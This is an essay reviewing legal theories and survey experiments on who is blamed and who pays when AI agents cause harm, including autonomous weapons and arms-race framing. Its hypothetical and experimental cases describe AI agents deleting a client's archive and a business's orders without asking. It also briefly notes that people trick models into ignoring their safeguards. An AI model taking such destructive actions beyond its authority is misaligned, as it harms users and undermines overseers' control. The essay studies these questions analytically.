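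Neither Weinstock nor Krook reports an experiment on whether comparing an AI agent to an animal changes how ordinary people assign blame, and none of the experiments described in earlier sections used the comparison. The American survey of metaphors gives some reason to doubt that it would lead people to blame the owner, since the people quoted there who compared AI to a wolf or a dog did not mention one. Lawyers think of the owner immediately because they are looking for somebody to sue, but other people may think only of the danger the animal poses.

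### A dangerous activity

Some activities remain risky however carefully people do them. A demolition firm can follow every rule and still send rock through a neighbour's roof. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, and hold whoever carries them out strictly liable for the resulting harm.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke University, argues that the law should treat advanced AI like dynamite and nuclear waste. He cites AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that the safeguards are imperfect, which means that some risk remains whatever the companies do. He suggests holding the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can collect the full amount from either. Judges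 and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what a careful company would have done, and companies would have a financial reason to develop better safeguards.

This rule would be the easiest for the studio to use, if it applied. The studio would need to show that the agent deleted the archive and that this was the kind of harm that makes such agents dangerous. The host's precautions would be irrelevant. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical harm to people or property, not financial loss or stolen data, so the studio would again have to persuade a court to count its archive as property.

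As the Institute for Law & AI describes it, the rule also requires the activity to be unusual. Running an experimental model with reduced safeguards on the open internet, as OpenAI did before the Medicare breach, might qualify. Tidying files with a rented agent probably wouldn't, because so many companies now use agents for office work. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Porcaro points out that state legislatures could change the law without waiting for Congress.

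Herbosch opposes strict liability for deployers because what they ought to do depends on how much the developer has told them. He adds that AI can benefit society in ways that neither developers nor users are paid for. Self-driving cars, for example, may prevent future accidents that today's buyers won't pay to avoid. If companies must pay for all the harm AI causes but can't charge for all its benefits, they may hold back useful products. He proposes sharing part of the cost through insurance or public subsidies.

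Krook, who favours strict liability for developers when AI threatens society as a whole, also notes that researchers have tried for years, without success, to stop people from tricking AI models into ignoring their safeguards. Strict liability can't make a company take a precaution that nobody has invented, but it can make the company think harder about whether to run the model at all. Negligence law does this less well because a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

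### When nobody was careless

If the studio can prove that the host ignored an obvious precaution, the choice of comparison makes little difference to the host, which is likely to be liable for negligence anyway. The choice matters more when there is no careless human to find. Suppose that the host picked a good agent and checked it regularly, that the developer tested it well, and that no reasonable design would have been safer. The agent deletes the archive all the same. If courts accept lost data as a kind of harm they can compensate, and accept each comparison, these are the likely results:

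| Comparison | Who pays the studio |
| --- | --- |
| Product or tool | Probably nobody |
| Employee | The host, if a careful clerk would not have deleted the archive |
| Ordinary animal | Nobody, unless the host knew this agent had an unusual tendency to delete the wrong files |
| Dangerous animal | The host, as keeper |
| Dangerous activity | The host, and under Porcaro's proposal also whichever company was running the model |

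So a comparison can change what a court orders the host to pay by $40,000, even if it doesn't change what anybody thinks of the host. Under the last two rules, the host could have to pay the full amount even if everyone agreed that it had done nothing wrong.

The studio doesn't have to choose one comparison. In the same lawsuit, it can sue the host for negligence and the developer over a defective product, and also claim that the host is responsible for the agent's actions as it would be for a clerk's. The judge decides which rules can apply. At present, the negligence claim will probably survive and those based on more novel analogies probably will not. In an American trial, a jury may then decide whether the host took reasonable care, and jurors may have their own ideas about what an AI agent is.

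## Where blame on the AI goes when it cannot be held liable

An AI system can't be held liable, so jurors who blame one have to assign its share of the fault to somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues ran their mock-jury study to find out who receives that share.

They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees online and gave each of them two of four invented cases. In every case somebody loses $100,000, and none of the parties in court meant any harm. In one case, an electronics seller, Mr V, shares a web server with Mr U, who owns a restaurant. Mr U gives the password to an AI system called GenAIZ and asks it to fix his slow website. GenAIZ finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old are useless, and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted orders are Mr V's. Mr V had promised to manage the server properly but had ignored two emails recommending backups. He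 sues Mr U and Z Inc., which developed and deployed GenAIZ.

The other cases involve a cloned voice used by a scammer, a weight-loss plan, and an unpublished novel that an AI system learns and repeats to strangers. Before judging any of them, participants learned that an act counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault twice, leaving the AI out the second time.

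### Who blamed the AI

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. Participants did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted data, but only 16% about the cloned voice and 10% about the weight-loss plan. In the last two cases, there was no evidence that the AI had contributed to the harm.

One participant gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave it 35% and connected its behaviour to the company, adding that GenAIZ could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

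People who saw more of a mind in AI hardly blamed it more. The correlation with the AI's share of fault was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. This is some evidence against the idea that people blame a machine because they think it can plan and control itself, but the test was weak. The questions were about the AI that participants use in daily life, and someone might think that her own chatbot plans very little but that GenAIZ understood what it was doing. Two thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible score to both questions about feeling, so the experience scores varied little.

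### Two measures of leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. How common it is depends on what one thinks should have happened to the AI's share. Three participants gave identical first answers in the case of the novel, then went different ways:

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
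| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as it did for juror A. Anything the victim or the user gains is then leakage:

absolute leakage = rise in the victim's share + rise in the user's share

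This comes to 0 points for juror A, 8 for juror B and 25 for juror C, who also took 10 points off the deployer.

But juror B may not have changed her mind about anybody. With the AI gone, her other three figures added up to only 85, and she scaled them up to 100. The proportional measure allows for this by comparing each second answer with

expected share = 100 × first share / (100 − AI's share)

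The victim's expected share is 100 × 10 / 85, or about 12%, and the user's is about 41%. Juror B gave these figures, so she shows no proportional leakage. Juror C gave the victim 13 points more than expected and the user 4 more, a total of 17.

These are the results for all the answers that had blamed the AI, ignoring very small changes:

| Who gained | Absolute measure (97 answers) | Proportional measure (95 answers) |
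| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The 73% does not clearly show that jurors failed to blame the right party. About 25 of the 97 answers concerned the cloned voice or the weight-loss plan, where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, so jurors had good reason not to give the deployer the AI's share of the blame. Even if all 25 count as leakage, 46 of the other 72 (64%) do too, so leakage was still common where the AI had done damage.

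The absolute measure also relies on a comparison. If the AI is like an employee, its share of the blame should go to its employer. Courts already do this with people. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. But it isn't obvious that Z Inc. is the employer in the deleted-data case. Mr U gave GenAIZ the password and the job, much as the hosting company did in the earlier example of the photography studio. If he is the employer, moving points from the AI to him is consistent with the employee comparison.

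No such argument applies to the victim. Participants gave the victim more blame in 40 of the 97 answers (41%) on the absolute measure and in 13 of 95 (14%) on the proportional one. Some of this increase may be people simply changing their minds, since nobody repeated the task with the AI still on the list. The cases also made the victim easy to blame, because every victim had contributed to the loss. People might be much less willing to move blame to a patient whose hospital's AI agent lost her records.

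### What the victim loses

Most American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence:

compensation = loss × (100% − victim's share)

On a loss of $100,000, juror A's verdict would give the author $90,000 and juror C's would give him $75,000. The amount he actually collects may be lower. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the user has no money, the author gets only what the deployer owes:

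| Verdict | Both defendants can pay | The user has no money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juror A | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Juror B | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror C | $75,000 | $30,000 |

A few places, including Maryland, still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. All three jurors had given the author 10% from the start, so he would get nothing there regardless of what happened to the AI's share. The leak matters for a victim who starts at zero. A juror might first give the victim nothing, the deployer 50%, the user 30% and the AI 20%, and then, with the AI removed, change the shares to 5% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 40% for the user. The victim would then get $95,000 under comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence. Scaling up the other shares in proportion would have left the victim's share at zero.

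Many states use a compromise rule that bars victims from compensation if their share of the blame reaches a threshold of about half. Under this rule, removing the AI's share and scaling up the others can leave the victim with nothing. For example, a juror might assign 45% of the blame to the victim and 15% to the AI in a case with $100,000 in damages. If the deployer takes over the AI's share, the victim gets $55,000. If the juror scales up the other shares instead, the victim's share rises to 53% and the compensation falls to zero, although the juror thinks no worse of the victim than before.

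Jurors who know the rules might adjust their figures to avoid such results. To test this, the researchers explained the rules in a third round and gave participants a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars. Among participants who learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the payment, and otherwise repeated the same explanation. The evidence is weakest for contributory negligence. An adjustment to zero seems most likely when the victim's share is between 1% and 20%, and only about a quarter of the answers from people who learned that rule were in that range.

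Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under juror C's verdict, the author could collect the full $75,000 from the deployer even if the user were bankrupt. The proposal wouldn't restore the $15,000 he lost when juror C raised the author's share of the blame, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help when blame shifts only to the victim.

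### Differences from a real trial

Participants judged one-paragraph cases alone, and no one's money depended on their answers. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, then argue with one another until they reach a verdict. A juror who wants to assign the AI's share of the blame to the victim would have to defend that to the others, who might change her mind or come to agree with her.

The first round also has no equivalent in court, where jurors never see the AI listed as a party. Listing it may have suggested to some participants that it could be at fault, and they then had to reassign the points they had given it. If another group had divided the fault only once, among the three legal persons, the researchers could have checked whether blaming the AI first changes the final verdict.

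All participants read about the same "generative AI system", so the experiment can't show whether calling GenAIZ an employee would send more of its share to Z Inc., or whether calling it a tool would send more to Mr U. It does show that a metaphor could affect a verdict by changing whom jurors think the AI belongs to, even if they see the same amount of fault in the AI.

### The moral crumple zone

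A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people in automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, though they had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots. They did make mistakes, but two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped at extreme angles because the computer rejected its own readings, then started again whenever a pilot lowered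 the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Something similar happened in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

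Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the public heard about the accidents. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident. This fits the path model of blame if people overestimate how much an operator could have done, as they seem to with drivers of partly automated cars. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common crumple zones are.

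The mock jurors also blamed humans, but for a different reason. In Elish's cases, people think the machine worked and the human failed. The jurors who blamed GenAIZ thought the machine had failed, and gave its share of the blame to humans because the law left them no choice. The user, who was nearest to the machine, received more blame in about half of these answers on the absolute measure but in only 17% on the proportional one.

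*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a machine can increase the blame on the person working with it. In four experiments, about 1,800 people in total read about a two-member team that makes a harmful mistake with bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories leave it unclear which member caused the mistake. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a human. They did this even when they had to imagine being that human member. The difference seemed to come from how free to act they thought the AI was. As in the mock-jury study, perceived mind did not explain it.

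This finding and the result of the ALEX-3 experiment could both hold, because the studies made different comparisons. In the ALEX-3 experiment, some managers who supervised an AI employee took less of the accountability for themselves than others who had used an AI tool. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Someone could feel less responsible beside an AI employee than with a tool, and still more responsible than beside a human colleague. All four experiments were about bank lending, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

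### Employees who answer for an AI's decision

Some employees have to answer for automated decisions every day, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, including five bank employees whose software approves or refuses loans. One said of her customers, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had two clients in very similar situations, but only one got a loan, and all he could say was that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had missed this, but had few ways to add the information or change the result.

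Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker must answer for a decision that the system makes. The doctors they interviewed, by contrast, could overrule the software, which only advised them. An employer who puts a person next to an AI system can therefore give her real control over it or only the job of apologising for it. The usual phrase, *human in the loop*, covers both arrangements. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that putting a human in the loop can shift liability to users and contractors while the companies that supply the AI disclaim responsibility.

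The interviews show that these workers have to explain the decisions, but not that anyone blames them, because the researchers did not speak to customers. A refused applicant may be angry with the bank and feel sorry for the clerk. An AI agent that chooses its own methods is also more complex than the loan software, and would probably be harder to explain.

Like the Brookings commentary, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects to rules that treat agents as if they decide, because accountability can shift to a "non-existent subject". It argues that responsibility should lie entirely with the humans who configure the agent. The mock jurors' judgments give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. When the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, the jurors placed all of the blame on legal persons, but often on the victim or the user. The person who configured the agent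 may also be a junior technician following instructions, and the rule would then create the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes.

### Punishing a machine that people think is unaware

Some people want more than compensation from somebody else. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, a separate study from the one on bail decisions, asked 3,315 Americans about a harm in medicine or war. Depending on the version, an AI program, a robot or a human had caused it. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3:

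| Question | AI program or robot | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How responsible is it? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much should it be punished? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish the AI a fair amount, even though they thought it was barely aware of its actions. On average, they doubted that punishment would give it what it deserved or deter it from doing the same again. They also opposed letting AI own assets, which it would need to pay a fine or compensate anyone. The philosopher John Danaher had predicted part of this in 2016, when he described a "retribution gap" between people's wish to punish someone for a harm and the lack of anyone who deserves it.

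People may be less inconsistent than the averages suggest. Many participants wanted no punishment for the AI, and those who wanted more were more likely to think it would work. Lima and colleagues did not ask what punishment participants had in mind, and it may have been something milder than the word suggests. On average, participants thought punishment could serve only one purpose, reform, since an AI can learn from its mistakes, and it is not irrational to want the developer to retrain a faulty system.

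Participants wanted to punish the AI, but they also held the manufacturer and the other people and organisations around it responsible. They gave all of these except the supervisor more of the responsibility when the AI was fully autonomous than when a human supervised it. Nobody has tested whether punishing the company would satisfy people who want the AI punished. At least one mock juror seemed content with that, explaining that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

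## Comparisons with weapons: perceived danger and policy preferences

Ordinary people seldom call AI a weapon, but politicians, executives and researchers often talk about AI and weapons together. They mean at least three different things by this, and who is responsible depends on which one they mean.

Some comparisons between AI and weapons mean that AI is as dangerous as a weapon. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares only the size of the dangers and doesn't suggest who would be at fault. But people who take the comparison further may ask who has the weapon and who let them have it, and might then want governments to license AI developers and limit who can obtain the most powerful models.

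Others call the development of AI an arms race. If one country has to hurry because its rival is hurrying, it can justify its own risks by holding the rival responsible for them. People use the comparison to argue for building AI faster, but also for a treaty that would slow both countries down.

Armies also put AI into literal weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input after launch. If it kills people unlawfully, the operator, the commander and the maker could all be blamed. Many campaigners want a treaty to ban such weapons.

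A person's opinions can differ across these three subjects. For example, someone may want a ban on killer robots and still want her own country to build the best chatbots.

### Articles about the benefits and dangers of AI

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, which makes international cooperation more likely. It cites the 2023 statement, polls in which about 60% of people supported a six-month pause in AI development, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year. But this sequence doesn't show that comparing AI to nuclear war changed anyone's mind. Many people also used a chatbot for the first time in 2023, which could have worried them without any comparison.

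Experiments can separate these causes. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read only a short definition of AI. Others also read a mock news article of about 400 words, either on how AI would improve people's lives or on its dangers, such as surveillance and harm by unfeeling robots. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the changes compared with people who read only the definition:

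| Question | Benefits article | Dangers article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No reliable change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No reliable change | +0.31 |

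(The published text gives identical figures for the second and third questions, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The article about AI's dangers made people much more pessimistic about AI, but its effect on their support for regulation was only about a quarter as large. Hou and colleagues' packet on AI dangers likewise changed people's opinions of AI but not whom they held responsible for particular harms.

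The comparison with the definition group is a little unfair, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article and could not apply this filter to the definition group, which had no article to read. Comparing the two article groups avoids this problem. They differed by 1.2 points on the first question, so the content of an article clearly matters.

But the dangers article gave readers reasons to worry rather than a comparison with a weapon, and a comparison alone would probably affect readers less than 400 words of argument. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence, which is closer to a slogan. Among people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read one about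 AI's benefits.

Talk of catastrophe may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Comparing AI to a nuclear bomb could therefore frighten people without prompting them to write to their representative.

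No published experiment appears to have described AI as a weapon and measured whom people then blamed. Researchers looking for better ways to describe AI have tended to try other metaphors. For example, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports on interviews with 50 Americans in December 2022 that tried out seven metaphors, including an amplifier, a credit score and a rigged game, but not a weapon. A rigged game implies that somebody rigged it, but a weapon could lead people to blame the person who fired it, the person who left it unsecured or the company that sold it. We don't know which they would choose.

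### Does talk of an arms race change what people want?

The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of a campaign by technology executives, who benefit from the story of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians then use the race as a reason not to regulate. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

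In the path model, the race gives an AI company a justification. A company that skips a safety test looks careless unless people believe that running the test would let a hostile government develop the technology first.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that most scholars of the subject don't think AI development as a whole is an arms race. Their main reason is that AI, unlike a missile, has uses throughout the economy. They see a possible arms race in military AI. Some prefer to call the wider competition a "technology race", a more accurate term that still suggests somebody will win.

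The best-known experiment on the subject can't show whether the words "arms race" matter. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report from 2019, all the American participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, according to a security official.
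- The race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted one policy were hardly less likely to want the other.

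Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war and had no such effect, so fear of war may not be the explanation. Since everyone had read about an arms race, the experiment tests arguments about a race that people already believe in. Testing the label "arms race" would have required a group that read about the same investments without it.

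In a much smaller experiment, about 40 Americans imagined being president and had to decide whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Of the conservatives, 90% authorised the strike, compared with 20% of the liberals. The scenario did not measurably change support for international cooperation on AI, which both groups supported about equally. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Support for cooperation was also high from the start, which left little room for it to rise.

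Newer polls suggest that belief in a rival does affect support, at least for weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, of whom 39% supported developing weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked about a case where another country was developing them. The second question adds a new fact, so the rise isn't a framing effect. But it suggests that the story of a race could be effective because people who hear it may come to believe that another country is developing these weapons.

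The same people may not accept the argument for AI in general. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters would choose stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. This can be consistent with RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, because a voter can consider leadership crucial and still put safety first when she has to choose. Polls that don't make people choose between the two will tend to overstate support for racing.

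### Responsibility for a robot's war crime

Experiments on real weapons have measured responsibility directly. One is based on a 2007 example by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for this. Blaming the commander would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. He also thought that people would balk at calling a machine morally responsible.

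*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) reports an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was an experienced human for half of the participants and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions", for the rest. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on separate seven-point scales.

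Participants held the AI pilot much less responsible than the human one (d = 0.89), but the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow was therefore wrong to expect that people would be unwilling to hold an AI responsible. Participants also held General Smith more responsible when he had sent the AI rather than the human (d = 0.65). This increase was similar in all three countries, ranging from 0.58 in the United States to 0.73 in Germany.

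Kneer and Christen write that people "partially exculpate" humans who work with autonomous systems, even though participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. They seem to be comparing the general with Woods, the human pilot. Participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Replacing the pilot with an AI removes the person people would have blamed most, and the general takes on only some of that responsibility. Participants assigned the rest to the AI, so the average rating for the pilot and the general together was about the same in both versions.

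People seem to blame soldiers less when the weapons they operate are more autonomous. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a drone killed civilians by mistake, people blamed its operator less the more autonomous the drone was.

The findings on the general and the operator are consistent if people consider what each could have done. When a drone selects its own targets, its operator has less chance to prevent a mistake. A general still decides whether to send it, and he may seem more reckless for trusting a machine than for trusting an experienced pilot. This explanation needs testing because Kneer and Christen's story is about a deliberate crime, while Zwald and colleagues' is about a mistake. In Dawtry and Callan's story about a military robot, making the robot more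 sophisticated had no clear effect on judgments of the commander or the operator. But the commander sent a robot in both versions, so he looked equally willing to rely on one.

Kneer and Christen didn't ask about the company that built EMEX2. This omission matters when applying the result to ordinary AI agents, because critics worry mostly that developers will escape blame. The closest parallel to General Smith is the deployer, such as a hospital that lets an agent manage its records in place of a clerk. If people judge a hospital as they judge a general, they will blame it more for the agent's mistakes than for a clerk's.

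Moral responsibility also differs from guilt under the laws of war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers, who commit no crime if they kill civilians by honest mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that we shouldn't accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two gaps are hard to compare. Heller is right that human soldiers are the relevant baseline for deciding whether a new weapon makes things worse, but a state that could close both gaps would have no reason to leave either open.

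### Accountability and support for a ban

Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that nobody would be accountable for them. In a 2020 poll cited by *Algorithmic Aversion?*, about 53% of opponents agreed. If this were an important reason for their opposition, they should become more willing to accept the weapons after learning that an officer will answer for any deaths.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which 999 Americans read about a United Nations operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Telling them that the military leadership would be responsible for civilian deaths did not increase support for the autonomous drone, but telling them that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target increased support a lot.

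Perhaps the assurance added nothing because people already assumed the commander was responsible, as Kneer and Christen's participants did. Or perhaps people mention accountability in polls because it sounds like a good reason, when they really fear a machine that shoots the wrong person. In either case, settling who is responsible may not make people more comfortable with a dangerous system.

Accuracy also matters to people outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

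These opinions could have legal consequences. The Martens Clause, a legal provision, invokes the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate it. When the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 Americans in the summer of 2025, majorities of both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But if much of that support depends on a belief that the weapons make more mistakes than soldiers do, it could disappear as the weapons become more accurate.

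### How a comparison can enter policy

Comparisons could affect policy even if they hardly affect the public, because officials and judges make many of the decisions. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews 55 analogies for AI, including "weapon" and "nuclear weapons", and describes several points at which analogies can influence policy.

How AI is described can affect which problems people choose to work on. Campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by describing the injuries in graphic detail, but similar descriptions gained less support for the campaign against killer robots. How AI is defined also affects which country seems to be ahead, and therefore whether officials believe they are losing a race.

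A comparison can affect who officials think should regulate AI. Officials who think of it as a product will look to product safety rules, which may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Those who compare it to nuclear technology will look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This choice can determine which experts regulators hire and what those experts inspect, long after people forget the comparison.

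Lawyers offer competing analogies in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Others answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The company looks like a copier if the judge accepts the first analogy, but it may have done nothing that copyright law covers if the judge accepts the second.

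Maas also cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, whose effect later turned out to be much smaller. His legal examples don't depend on that experiment, since a judge can adopt an analogy deliberately and give reasons. It is harder to show that an analogy caused a policy, because a minister who already wants strict control of AI has good reason to compare it to a bomb and would probably want the same controls without the comparison.

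### For and against the nuclear comparison

People who compare AI to nuclear technology point out that both have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. Few other technologies offer experience of governing such a danger. Hatz argues that this experience is useful even where the technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason.

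The comparison has also led to proposals that governments control the advanced chips developers need to train powerful models. Governments control uranium for a similar reason, since nobody can build a bomb without nuclear material.

Most objections concern the limits of such proposals. Chips don't give off radiation, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and controls on chips can't get them back. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face the same danger.

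These are good objections to copying the IAEA but weaker ones to studying nuclear history, since it is also useful to learn why a policy would fail for AI. Many of the works in Hatz's review raise them. But Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear technology, so they were likely to find some. The review would mostly have missed researchers who thought the comparison useless, because they would have written about something else.

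Nuclear power is a more helpful comparison than nuclear weapons for deciding who should pay for harm. Hatz notes that laws on nuclear accidents often make the plant's operator liable, cap the amount it can owe, and require insurance or a government guarantee. This resembles strict liability for dangerous activities, but the cap protects the company. Under a similar law for AI, victims would know whom to sue, but lawmakers would first have to define the operator of an AI agent. That would be as hard as deciding who the agent's keeper is under a law modelled on the one for animals.
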